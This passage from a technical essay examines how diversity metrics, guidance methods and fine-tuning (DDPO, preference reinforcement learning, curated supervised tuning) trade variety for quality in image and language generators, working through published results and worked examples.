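The pairwise form averages a distance of 0 or 1 over all pairs of outputs. In the main text, the distance is 0 if both outputs are invalid, or if both are valid and mean the same, and it is 1 otherwise, so a valid output and an invalid one count as different. Suppose half of a model's 32 programs crash and the other half all do the same thing. Of the 496 pairs, 256 contain one program that crashes and one that runs, so the model scores 0.52. If the developer repairs the crashing programs so that all 32 do the same thing, the score drops to 0. The formula can thus give a model a higher score because of its errors, which the measure is supposed to prevent.

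An appendix to the paper gives a different rule, in which the distance is 0 whenever either output is invalid. Both of these models then score 0, as they should. The two rules are easy to compare using the formula for D:

`appendix version = g² × Dgg`

`main-text version = g² × Dgg + 2g(1−g)`

Dgg is the share of valid pairs that differ in meaning. The appendix version keeps only the formula's first term, while the main-text version also gives every mixed pair a distance of 1.

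It is unclear which rule produced the published scores. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model without example prompts, Shypula and colleagues list 11.9% of programs as valid and a semantic diversity of 16.0%. Diversity can exceed the valid share under the main-text version of the rule, as it does here, but not under the count form or the appendix version. However, the embedding diversity in the same table rises with tuning, which contradicts the paper's main results, so some columns may be mislabeled. If the scores do come from the main-text rule, a model whose valid programs were all identical could have gone from 0.21 to 0.47 merely because 38% of its programs were valid instead of 12%.

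For stories and other prose, where no program can check validity, Shypula and colleagues use a soft form. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rates the quality of each output and the similarity of each pair, both on scales that run up to 1. The distance between outputs x and y is then

`quality of x × quality of y × ( 1 − similarity of x and y )`

They also tried a version with a cut-off of 0.5 for both quality and distance. The printed formula applies the quality cut-off to only one output in each pair, presumably by mistake.

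*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the Vendi score in a similar spirit. The formula, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, give it, is

`quality-weighted Vendi score = mean quality × Vendi score`

The metaphors about time are a good test of all these scores. In the table, every sensible metaphor has a quality of 1 and every garbled one has a quality of 0.

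| Batch of twenty | Count form | Pairwise, main text | Pairwise, appendix | Quality-weighted Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 garbled, 8 rivers, 1 glacier, 1 calligrapher | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 4.4 |
| 16 rivers, 2 glaciers, 2 calligraphers | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 18 rivers, 1 glacier, 1 calligrapher | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 20 rivers | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The quality-weighted Vendi score fails this test. It ranks the batch with ten garbled answers first, at more than twice the score of a batch with the same mix of good answers and no errors. The score multiplies the whole batch's quality by its variety, and the ten garbled answers, which all differ, raise variety by a larger factor than they lower quality. Multiplying g by the Vendi score of the good answers alone would fix this, giving the four batches scores of 0.9, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.0.

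The count form gives the first three batches the same score because it does not depend on the balance between kinds. The appendix version of the pairwise form does depend on balance, but it also rises when a model is right more often. As a result, the batch with eighteen rivers scores higher than the original batch, even though its good answers are more alike.

### How much variety does an improvement in quality buy?

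Every combined score sets how much loss of variety a given gain in quality can offset. The appendix version of the pairwise form squares g, so if g rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the score goes up unless Dgg falls by more than 72%. In the running example, the same formula applied to embedding distances gives 0.05 before tuning and 0.09 after, an increase of 80%, even though the good outputs are only half as varied after tuning. The soft form makes the same trade-off when all of a model's outputs are equally good.

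Quality enters the quality-weighted Vendi score only once, so the same rise in g offsets a fall of up to 47% in the Vendi score. The size of the fall that it offsets depends on where the quality scale starts. Suppose one model has a mean quality of 0.5 and a Vendi score of 4, and another has 0.9 and 2. The first model scores higher, at 2.0 to 1.8. If the researcher moves the zero point of the scale up by 0.4, the mean qualities become 0.1 and 0.5, and the second model scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.4, even though the outputs are the same.

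Where zero falls on the quality scale can also decide a real comparison. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared seven algorithms that searched for generated portraits of Tom Cruise with different ages and hair lengths. Four had a mean quality at or below zero, so their quality-weighted Vendi scores were 0, however varied their portraits were. Shypula and colleagues used a judge that rates each criterion from 1 to 10, and they divided the total by the maximum, so even the worst possible story has a quality of 0.1 rather than 0.

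The count form has no fixed rate because it depends on how many outputs the researcher draws. If a model has four equally common kinds of valid output, 32 draws will almost certainly include all four, and the score is about 0.12 whether g is 0.5 or 0.95. If it has a thousand kinds, nearly every valid output is of a new kind, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.94.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also use an older measure, the QD Score, which divides the possible outputs into cells and adds up the quality of the best output in each occupied cell. If each kind of metaphor is one cell, the first three batches in the table score 3 and the last scores 1. Garbled answers with a quality of 0 add nothing, however varied they are. Like the count form, the QD Score ignores balance, and someone has to define the cells.

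The appropriate rate depends on the user. A programmer who plans to test 32 programs and keep one of each kind cares about something close to the count form. Someone who will see only two outputs and needs both to work cares about g² × Dgg, the chance that both are valid and differ from each other. Neither score shows whether the valid outputs have become less varied, so Shypula and colleagues also compared valid programs alone. In that comparison, preference-tuned models had less variety than SFT models, despite having higher effective diversity.

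### Traps in filtering

Comparing only the good outputs can distort the result in several ways. The simplest is that filtering leaves the models with different numbers of outputs. On GSM8K, the base model that Karouzos and colleagues tested had about 8.5 correct answers in 16, and the tuned models had up to about 15. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of outputs, as Farnia and colleagues proved for its logarithm, so the tuned models' extra correct answers inflate their scores and hide some of their loss of variety.

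Dividing the number of different meanings by the number of valid outputs creates the opposite bias. Suppose two models choose among the same four meanings with equal probability, but one produces eight valid outputs and the other fifteen. The eight contain 3.6 meanings on average, or 0.45 per output, and the fifteen contain 3.9, or 0.26 per output, so the more reliable model looks less diverse. Shypula and colleagues noticed this effect and switched to the pairwise form to compare valid programs. The mean distance between pairs avoids both biases, though it is noisier when few outputs are valid.

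Prompts with fewer than two good outputs drop out of the measurement, because it takes two outputs to measure a distance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the base model in Karouzos and colleagues' study solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. At most 23 problems can therefore have counted towards its diversity among correct outputs, while nearly all of them could count for the final Think and Instruct models, which solved at least 95%.

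This matters because the surviving prompts are usually the easy ones. If half the prompts are easy, with a Dgg of 0.1, and half are hard, with a Dgg of 0.3, a base model that succeeds only on the easy prompts averages 0.1. A tuned model that succeeds on all of them, with the same variety on each prompt, averages 0.2. Diversity among good outputs appears to have doubled, so a real loss of up to half could go unnoticed.

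Whether tuning reduces the variety of good outputs can also depend on how "good" is defined. In the four-output model from the second section, output B has a reward of 0.8, a little below A and C. With a threshold of 0.5, B counts as good, and tuning at b = 0.1 reduces the effective number of good outputs from 2.7 to 2.3. With a threshold of 0.9, B counts as an error and only A and C are good. Tuning does not change the ratio between A and C, so the effective number stays at 1.8.

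Shypula and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the definition of validity. They repeated the programming study with a stricter rule that accepted only lists of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, and changed the prompts to ask for them. Most comparisons came out the same way, but the gap in effective diversity between DPO and reinforcement learning, which had been small and not statistically significant, became larger and significant, in favour of DPO.

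Filters also miss some errors, which can make the good outputs seem to have lost variety when they haven't. Suppose the filter accepts every good output but also lets through a tenth of the bad ones. For the base model in the running example, 9% of the accepted outputs are errors, and the mean distance among accepted outputs is 0.245 instead of 0.20. For a model with g at 0.95 and the same variety among its good outputs, only 0.5% of the accepted outputs are errors, and the mean distance is 0.203. The researcher would therefore measure a 17% fall even though the good outputs are as varied as before.

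A filter that rejects unusual outputs makes the opposite mistake and counts lost variety as errors removed. If a judge accepts the river metaphors but rejects the glacier and the calligrapher along with the gibberish, only eight of the base model's answers count as good, all of them rivers. The tuned model's twenty rivers are no less varied than those eight, so the whole loss looks like error removal, even though two good metaphors have gone. The problem is worst when the developer has trained the model to satisfy the same judge, because training then discourages the same good outputs that the filter rejects. The later discussion of tasks with no single correct answer gives evidence that some judges do favour familiar outputs.

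### A procedure that avoids most of the problems

A researcher can separately report how often each model is right and how varied its good outputs are, instead of dividing the fall in D.

1. Choose the quality test before looking at the diversity scores, and prefer one that played no part in training. Read a sample of the rejected outputs, especially those unlike anything the test accepted, and a sample of the accepted ones. This gives a rough idea of how many unusual good outputs the test discards and how many errors it misses.

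2. Give both models the same prompts and state the sampling settings. The settings can change both g and the variety of the good outputs. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, though the recommended setting for their base model was 1.0. Across all outputs, the base model's diversity was 11% lower on average with their settings than with the recommended ones.

3. Record g for each prompt, using a fixed number of draws. Then keep drawing until each model has the same number of good outputs for that prompt, such as ten. This can be expensive. A model that succeeds 1.6% of the time needs about 625 draws to produce ten successes, so the researcher will have to set a limit.

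4. Compute the diversity of those good outputs, and average it over the prompts on which both models reached the required number. Report how many prompts dropped out. If most of the hard prompts are missing, the result applies only to the easy ones.

5. Repeat the comparison at several quality thresholds. If diversity among good outputs falls at every threshold, the narrowing does not depend on where the researcher draws the line. If it falls only at low thresholds, the model may have lost middling outputs such as B, and people have to judge whether those were worth keeping.

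For the running example, one would report that g rose from 0.50 to 0.95 and the mean distance between good outputs fell from 0.20 to 0.10. To explain the fall in D as well, one can add Dgb and Dbb for both models and the share of the fall due to narrowing, calculated in both orders (9% or 31% here).

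## Do image generators lose variety when their bad samples are removed?

Guidance is the most common way to remove broken images from a diffusion model's output. It acts only during sampling, so the same trained network can run with and without it, and comparing the results shows most clearly what else is lost with the bad samples. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, and its effects are harder to interpret because most studies report a single quality score and a single diversity score across all images.

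### Extrapolating away from a weaker prediction

At each step of sampling, a network called a denoiser takes a noisy image and predicts the clean image behind it. Guidance runs two denoisers on the same noisy image and extrapolates from the weaker prediction through the stronger one:

`guided prediction = weak + w × ( strong − weak )`

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the result is the strong denoiser's prediction, and above 1 it moves past that prediction, away from the weak one. If the weak denoiser predicts a brightness of 0.4 for a pixel and the strong one predicts 0.5, a scale of 3 gives 0.7.

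Classifier-free guidance, the usual form of guidance, gets both predictions from the same network. The strong one uses the prompt or class label, and the weak one leaves it blank. Extrapolating from the weak prediction past the strong one exaggerates whatever the prompt or label adds.

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) explains why a diffusion model needs this help. Its training objective behaves much like the mass-covering divergences described earlier, which heavily penalize a model for giving any training example too little probability. A network of limited size cannot fit the data exactly, so it spreads probability into regions with few or no real images. Samples from those regions look strange or broken.

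Classifier-free guidance removes many of these outliers, and Karras and colleagues argue that the label has little to do with it. In their account, the unlabelled denoiser's distribution is even more spread out than the labelled one's, because it must cover every class at once and usually gets only a small part of the training. Guidance moves samples away from the unlabelled denoiser's prediction, and therefore inward, towards the real data.

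In a rough one-dimensional example, the real data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the strong model's curve has a variance of 1.25, and the weak model's has a variance of 1.67. Guidance with weight w pushes samples towards a density proportional to (strong density)^w × (weak density)^(1−w). The inverse variance of this density is w/1.25 + (1−w)/1.67, which is 1 at w = 2, so its variance matches that of the real data. At w = 4 the variance is 0.71, so samples like those at the edges of the real data become too rare.

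Classifier-free guidance also reduces variety by favoring images that clearly match their label. In theory, it multiplies each image's density by the probability of the label given the image, raised to the power w − 1. Suppose two photographs of a husky are equally good, but one is unmistakably a husky and the other could equally be a wolf. At w = 4, the ambiguous photograph loses seven eighths of its density relative to the other. This would happen even if both denoisers were perfect. Karras and colleagues add that real sampling does not follow this density exactly and can drop even more images.

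### A test with a known answer

Karras and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane to see both effects. The points formed two classes, each shaped like a branching twig, so the researchers knew exactly where good samples should fall. Then they sampled one class in several ways.

| Sampling method | Outliers | Branches of the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Many | Present |
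| Classifier-free guidance, w = 4 | Gone | Whole branches missing |
| Uniform sharpening of the model's distribution | Mostly gone | Outer branches empty |
| Guidance by a weaker copy of the model | Gone | Present |

The missing branches were correct samples, so classifier-free guidance had reduced variety as well as removing errors. The known true distribution serves as a quality filter, which the studies of real images lack. The results are plots, though, without counts of the samples on each branch.

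Autoguidance, the method in the last row, uses two denoisers with the same label and training data, but the weak one is smaller and less trained. The difference between their predictions therefore contains no extra push towards the label. Karras and colleagues expect the weak model to make the same kinds of error as the strong one, only larger, so extrapolating away from it should reduce the strong model's errors.

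"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" reports a test on a deliberately damaged image generator. The undamaged model had an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet (lower is better). Randomly switching off 5% of the network's units (dropout) raised the FID to 4.98, and 10% dropout raised it to 15.00. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version, at a guidance weight of w = 2.25, lowered the FID to 2.55. Adding noise to the input instead gave a similar result, with two models that had FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73 reaching 2.56 when combined. Guidance did not help when one model had dropout and the other had extra noise.

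The main experiments used undamaged EDM2 models, with the guidance scale tuned separately for each method. The limited-interval version applies classifier-free guidance only at some noise levels.

| FID on ImageNet | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Classifier-free, limited interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S (small) | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL (large) | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

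FID cannot separate errors from missing variety, but a lower score puts a tighter limit on both. Autoguidance almost halved the small model's FID, which would be difficult if the method had removed much of the variety that the Inception network represents. The loss of rare kinds of image could still go unnoticed because they affect the score so little. Karras and colleagues left precision and recall to future work.

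The sample images match the scores. As the guidance scale increased, classifier-free guidance turned an unusual palace into an idealized one, while autoguidance kept a wider range of compositions. With DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model, autoguidance preserved more of the style and layout than classifier-free guidance, which simplified them.

### Does guidance correct errors or restore variance?

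In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that guidance corrects the denoiser's errors. They measured how far guided predictions were from the true clean images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, the published guidance scale of 4.5 raised the squared error at every sampling step, by up to four times. For most of the models they tested, the scale with the smallest error was 1 or less. Guidance therefore makes the individual predictions less accurate, even though it improves the finished images.

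Their explanation starts with the denoiser, which learns to predict the average of the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one. These averages vary less than the clean images themselves. Suppose every clean value is either −1 or +1, with equal frequency, and each noisy value makes one of the two 80% likely. The best predictions are then −0.6 and +0.6, which have a variance of 0.36, while the data have a variance of 1.

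Backour and colleagues propose choosing the guidance scale w so that the guided predictions vary as much as the real data. The rule requires only the two denoisers' predictions on some noisy real examples. It gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose published scale is 7.5, and 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Across eleven generators of images, video, audio and motion, its scales had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the published ones, which is impressive for a rule with nothing to tune. But developers probably chose many of the published scales by eye, so the agreement is more direct evidence that the rule predicts people's taste than that it explains why guidance works.

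The proposed mechanism depends on random errors in training. Backour and colleagues trained 1,024 small networks at each of several training-set sizes and compared their predictions for the same noisy input. The predictions scattered around the true average in a shrunken copy of the pattern formed by the possible clean samples. In the simplest model, a strong denoiser behaves like the average of m1 random clean samples and a weak one like the average of m0. A guided prediction then has this share of the full variance:

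`w²/m1 + (1−w)²/m0`

If m1 is 40 and m0 is 15, the strong denoiser alone has 2.5% of the variance. At w = 4, the share is 16/40 + 9/15 = 1. The share is also 1 at w ≈ −2.5, where the prediction lies beyond the weak denoiser, on the side away from the strong one.

So guidance should sometimes work in both directions. Backour and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a model trained on different images. Guiding either model away from the other improved both FID and a version of FID that uses DINOv2 embeddings. Every blend between the two models was worse than either alone. These results are hard to explain if guidance works only by moving away from the model with the larger errors. Two more pairs of models behaved the same way, but some pairs did not, and nobody has explained the difference.

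The theory also implies that an earlier version of the same model, which shares some of its random errors, needs a larger scale than an independently trained weak model. This prediction held only when the earlier version had received at least half of the final model's training, and the gap was smaller than predicted.

The dropout test fits both accounts. Mismatched damage could fail because the two models must share errors, as Karras and colleagues' account requires, or because the errors must have the right shape, as Backour and colleagues' account requires. Backour and colleagues found that adding random noise with the right variance but the wrong shape made images worse.

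### What the two accounts imply for variety

"Restoring variance" refers to the variance of the predictions at a single step. Backour and colleagues expect the finished images to become more alike. A given pair of trained denoisers always makes the same errors, and makes similar errors for similar inputs. Guidance amplifies these errors, so it pushes neighbouring noisy images in the same direction, and they end up as the same kind of picture.

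They demonstrated this on a mixture of ten clusters, using a sampler that added noise whose variance had exactly the right size and shape at each step. When the noise was independent for each sample, the results covered the clusters. When nearby samples shared the same noise, the results gathered on fewer clusters, and raising w with a real pair of denoisers had the same effect. The samples stayed on true clusters, so the missing outputs were good ones and losing them reduced variety.

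Both accounts therefore imply that classifier-free guidance removes good images, but they differ on autoguidance. Karras and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to the label, so guiding with a weaker copy of the model that has the same label should avoid it. Backour and colleagues argue that shared errors narrow the output even without a label, as in the ten clusters. A difference in guidance scale may reconcile the results. Karras and colleagues tuned autoguidance for the lowest FID, which gave a scale of about 2, and Backour and colleagues note that scales chosen this way are smaller than those given by their rule. Autoguidance might keep every branch at a moderate scale and lose some at a higher one.

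Measurements on real images are less decisive. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had its highest recall, measured with Inception embeddings, when it used no guidance. Some of that advantage may be spurious, because an unguided model makes more of the stray errors that inflate recall.

The scores at different scales are more informative. FID was best (13.4) at w = 1.6, where precision was 0.62. At w = 4.14, precision rose to 0.68 but FID worsened to 20.2. Individual images became more realistic, while the set as a whole matched the real photographs less closely. A loss of variety would produce this pattern, but so would a shift in colour or style across all the images.

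People preferred images made at the higher guidance scale. In an informal blind study with 1,458 votes from 41 people, the ratings imply that an image made at w = 4.14 would beat one made at w = 1.6 about 73% of the time. Voters chose the better of two images made from the same prompt at different settings, so the votes measure the appeal of single images, not the variety of a set. Developers who tune guidance by looking at single images will tend to set it too high for anyone who wants variety.

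### Sampling rare images on purpose

If a generator left out only broken images, making its samples more varied should bring those images back. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (Li, Aksan and colleagues, 2026) increased the share of rare images by sampling from the model's density raised to a power γ below 1. With γ = 0.5, three clusters holding 80%, 10% and 10% of the probability should end up with 59%, 21% and 21%. In a small test, the clusters ended up with 64%, 17% and 19%.

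The obvious way to do this also widens each cluster, which makes the images noisy and blurred. Li and colleagues cancel the widening by giving the network a lower noise level than the image actually has. They computed Vendi scores for images made from the same prompt and used a second model to check whether the images matched the prompt. For DiT, which takes class labels instead of prompts, they used an image classifier for this check.

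| Generator | Vendi score, before and after | Prompt or label match, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DiT | 13.45 → 13.86 | 0.879 → 0.859 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14.13 → 14.27 | 0.819 → 0.824 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 12.70 → 13.12 | 0.903 → 0.904 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 12.21 → 12.43 | 0.924 → 0.897 |

Two models gained variety without losing accuracy, but the gains were at most about 3% and within the reported margins of error. CADS, an older method that weakens the prompt's influence early in sampling, made larger changes. On DiT it raised the Vendi score to 15.03, but the label match fell to 0.745, so some of the added variety came from images of the wrong thing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it raised the Vendi score to 14.80 and left the prompt match at 0.820, which is modest evidence that the model can make good, varied images that normal sampling rarely produces. However, the match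 scores don't measure anatomical or other defects, so an image of an astronaut with three arms could still count as a match.

### Fine-tuning on 2,000 beautiful photographs

Developers can also train the network itself to produce better images. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on 1.1 billion captioned images, then applied supervised fine-tuning with a very small set of excellent ones. To build this set, they used automatic filters to cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000. General annotators reduced these to 20,000, and annotators who knew photography chose the final 2,000.

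For each prompt, people then compared an image from the tuned model with one from the base model. They found the tuned model's image more attractive 82.9% of the time on a standard set of 1,600 prompts and 91.2% on 2,100 prompts based on real use. Tuning on even 100 images had a large effect. The base model won 24.8% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion XL, a version tuned on 100 images won 60.3%, and a version tuned on 2,000 won 67.0%.

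A hundred photographs can't teach a model much about the world, so the result of tuning on them supports Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that the base model could already make attractive images and that tuning restricts it to them. They describe the tuned model's outputs as a high-quality subset of the original outputs, which would mean that tuning mostly removes errors.

The selection rules appear to have excluded more than flawed images. Annotators avoided monochrome pictures, dim light, cluttered backgrounds and compositions with all the subjects on one side. A dark, crowded photograph of a night market can be good and still break several of these rules. Fine-tuning on the chosen images makes the model less likely to generate anything they lack, including good pictures in other styles.

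Dai and colleagues checked one kind of variety and found that the tuned model could still draw the subjects people asked for, including in styles such as sketches and cartoons. On the standard prompts, its images matched the prompt better than the base model's in 36.7% of comparisons and worse in 21.0%, with the rest tied. They limited training to 15,000 steps because longer training on so few images made the model less general.

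None of this measures how much the images for a single prompt vary. The tuned model could win every comparison even if it drew every corgi from the same angle in the same light. Dai and colleagues' study is good evidence that quality rose, but because they report no diversity score, it gives no evidence about whether the images the model stopped producing were poor.

### Training on typical images

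In *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave typical photographs more weight during fine-tuning. They embedded each real photograph and measured its average distance to its nearest neighbours. The closer the neighbours, the higher the photograph's "pseudo density". Photographs above a density threshold had a weight of up to 33, and the others had a weight of 1. With a weight of 33 and the threshold at the median, the more typical half would make up 97% of the training batches.

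When the researchers tuned StyleGAN2, a generator of faces, to favour typical images, precision (a measure of quality) rose from 0.685 to 0.811 and recall (a measure of variety) fell from 0.493 to 0.387. Favouring unusual photographs had the opposite effect, with a precision of 0.558 and a recall of 0.564. Favouring typical images also raised FID from 2.79 to 36.24, because the generated faces as a set were far less like the training data, even though individual faces were closer to real ones.

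This is one of the few cases where we can tell from the design what kind of variety the training removed. The photographs with low weights were real, so they contained no generation errors. The new training target differed from the old one only in having fewer unusual photographs, so a model that matched it perfectly would have lost only good outputs. The actual model probably made fewer errors as well, because it generated fewer of the unusual faces that it drew badly. Li and colleagues observe that generated images with low density are often both more unusual and less realistic. When they increased the density of individual images, the backgrounds became simpler and objects disappeared.

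The size of the recall loss remains uncertain, since having fewer stray images would lower recall by itself. The effect also varied widely between models. The same weight of 33 barely changed Improved DDPM, a diffusion model trained on bedrooms. Its precision went from 0.727 to 0.749 and its recall from 0.172 to 0.168. One reason may be that, for StyleGAN2 and similar models, the method also reweights the generated images during training. If training converged, the two weights would multiply, giving typical images an advantage of about 1,000 to 1.

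### Rewarding attractive faces

Reinforcement learning can reduce an image generator's variety much further. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) treats each denoising step as a decision and rewards the model according to the finished image. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) applied DDPO to a generator of celebrity faces. The reward came from a network that rates images for beauty from 1 to 10. The training objective had no KL penalty, so nothing in it favoured keeping the original variety.

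The researchers also tested a hierarchical variant that adds some noise to an existing image and trains only the steps that remove that noise. This keeps the general structure of the face and mostly changes details. They chose the starting points by hand in one version and let the algorithm choose them in the dynamic version. They computed Vendi scores from CLIP embeddings of 2,142 images per model.

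| Model | Average beauty rating | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| Hierarchical, chosen by hand | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| Hierarchical, dynamic | 5.41 | 9.59 |

DDPO cut the effective number of faces by 56%, from 10.34 to 4.55. Barceló and colleagues did not sort the faces into good and bad, but the formula for combining two groups limits how much of that drop could come from removing broken faces. Suppose DDPO had removed only broken faces, so that the base model's good faces alone scored 4.55. If a tenth of the base model's faces were broken, its full batch could score at most 9.3, even if every broken face were completely unlike every other image. If the broken faces had a more realistic effective number of 20, more than a fifth of the base model's faces would have to be broken for the batch to reach 10.34. Unless the base model produced broken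 faces that often, DDPO removed good faces too.

The hierarchical version with hand-chosen starting points kept nearly all the variety but achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in reward. The dynamic version, which is a better comparison, achieved about two thirds of the gain with about an eighth of the loss in Vendi score. This suggests that most of DDPO's loss of variety was unnecessary for the improvement in ratings. Barceló and colleagues do not report DDPO's Vendi score at the point in training when its own rating was 5.41, which would be needed to confirm this.

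Two other rewards in the same study show that a diversity score says little about quality, since both changed the score but neither depends on whether a face looks right. When the researchers rewarded images that compress into small files, DDPO raised the Vendi score to 13.04 and shifted towards darker images. When they rewarded large files, the score fell to 8.63.

### Preference mode collapse

Most developers use rewards that predict human preferences. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how such a reward affects FLUX.1 Dev, a large text-to-image model, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They call it "preference mode collapse" when training raises a model's scores while its images converge on one look, such as glossy skin or overexposed light.

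The DivGenBench benchmark has 3,200 prompts in four groups of 800. The prompts ask for different faces, artistic styles, arrangements of objects, and tones such as dim light or black and white. Each group has its own measure.

- For faces, the score is the average similarity between face embeddings, so lower means more varied.
- For style, it estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images resemble, relative to other real paintings.
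- For layout, it measures how little the positions of objects overlap between images from the same prompt.
- For tone, it adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

The researchers trained FLUX with three existing reinforcement-learning methods and with their own, D²-Align. The training reward was HPS-v2.1, a network fine-tuned on people's choices between images. They also scored the resulting images with a separate beauty rating and with GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what its prompt describes.

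| Model | Training reward | Beauty rating | GenEval | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.310 | 6.42 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.07 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 5.89 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 6.61 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
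| D²-Align | 0.343 | 6.45 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the reward most, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, reduced variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by 75% and variation in tone by 59%.

Chen and colleagues applied no quality filter, but the removal of bad images is unlikely to explain the lost variety. If training had mainly removed bad images, GenEval accuracy should have risen, but with Flow-GRPO it fell from 0.663 to 0.517, so failures rose from 34% to 48%. The independent beauty rating also fell. Only the reward used in training rose substantially, as one would expect if the model had learned what raises that reward rather than how to make better images.

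DivGenBench also differs from most diversity tests in that its prompts specify the variety. One describes an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, and others describe people of other ages and origins. If a model generates nearly the same face each time, its images don't match most of the prompts, so lost variety is a kind of error here. The layout score is the exception, because it compares images made from a single prompt.

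Twenty people who looked at 80 sets of images could see the change. They chose which of five models best showed the requested variety without repetition. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

D²-Align tries to correct the reward model, HPS-v2.1, before training the generator. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's embedding. The researchers freeze the generator and learn a direction in which to shift the prompt embedding so that the generator's existing images score well. They then train the generator on the corrected reward, which should reduce the incentive to drift towards the style that HPS-v2.1 scores highly. The trained generator's images were more varied than those of the original FLUX on all four measures and received a higher reward.

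Training length confounds the comparison. Chen and colleagues trained the generator for 20 steps with D²-Align and SRPO, the two methods that kept variety, but for 300 steps with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, the two that lost it. The counts are not equivalent because the methods take different kinds of steps, but stopping early could explain part of the benefit. D²-Align's extra variety is also uncertain, because a few badly exposed images would raise its tone score.

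### Equal scores, unequal variety

Comparing two models with the same reward avoids part of this problem. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score well on a beauty rating, using a limited number of ratings. Its method, SQDF, uses a KL penalty to limit departures from the original model and gives less weight to the early denoising steps. The paper compared SQDF with SEIKO, an earlier method that also has a KL penalty.

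With one way of estimating uncertainty about the ratings, SQDF and SEIKO reached similar average beauty ratings, 7.87 and 7.80. SQDF's images varied more, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.53 against 0.24 for SEIKO, computed with the DreamSim encoder. SEIKO's images also matched their prompts much worse, scoring −1.69 on ImageReward against 1.14 for SQDF.

SQDF's images were more varied than SEIKO's, but their rating was no lower and they matched the prompts no worse. If SEIKO had lost only poor images, SQDF's extra variety should have lowered the rating or worsened the match. This is the best evidence among these fine-tuning studies that a reward-trained generator can lose variety without gaining quality. However, the comparison is not equivalent to a quality filter, because equal averages can come from different mixtures of good and bad images. SEIKO's distance also varied widely across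 the three training runs.

### Variety is decided early in sampling

Several of these experiments suggest that variety and fine detail are set at different stages of image generation. In their temperature experiments, Li and colleagues divided sampling into thirds. Raising the temperature in the first third, when the image is mostly noise, changed the whole composition, while raising it in the last third changed only fine details. Barceló and colleagues started images with the DDPO-trained model and switched to the original model partway through. Even switching at the midpoint made little difference, so the trained model had already determined most of the picture by then. When Kang and colleagues gave the early steps full weight in training, the beauty rating ended up higher but variety and prompt match dropped.

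Backour and colleagues found the same division in classifier-free guidance. At high noise levels, the difference between the labelled and unlabelled predictions was almost entirely information about the label, and guidance made FID worse. At lower levels, the difference came mostly from the networks' errors, and guidance improved FID by 4% to 10%. Much of the loss of variety may therefore come from different steps than much of the gain in quality.

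Starting with weak guidance and strengthening it during sampling may keep some good images that would otherwise be lost. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a schedule that steadily raises the guidance scale had a recall of 0.621 with DINOv2 embeddings, compared with 0.555 for the published constant scale. Precision was almost the same, at 0.733 for the schedule and 0.744 for the constant scale. The schedule's average scale was 3.3 instead of 4.5, so weaker guidance overall explains some of the gain in recall. Voters who compared single images still rated the schedule below a constant scale of 4.14.

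## How much of the diversity lost by fine-tuned language models was error?

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues showed that preference tuning can improve a language model's answers while making them much more alike. They trained one version of the base model LLaMA 7B with SFT alone, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained another with SFT and then RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version.

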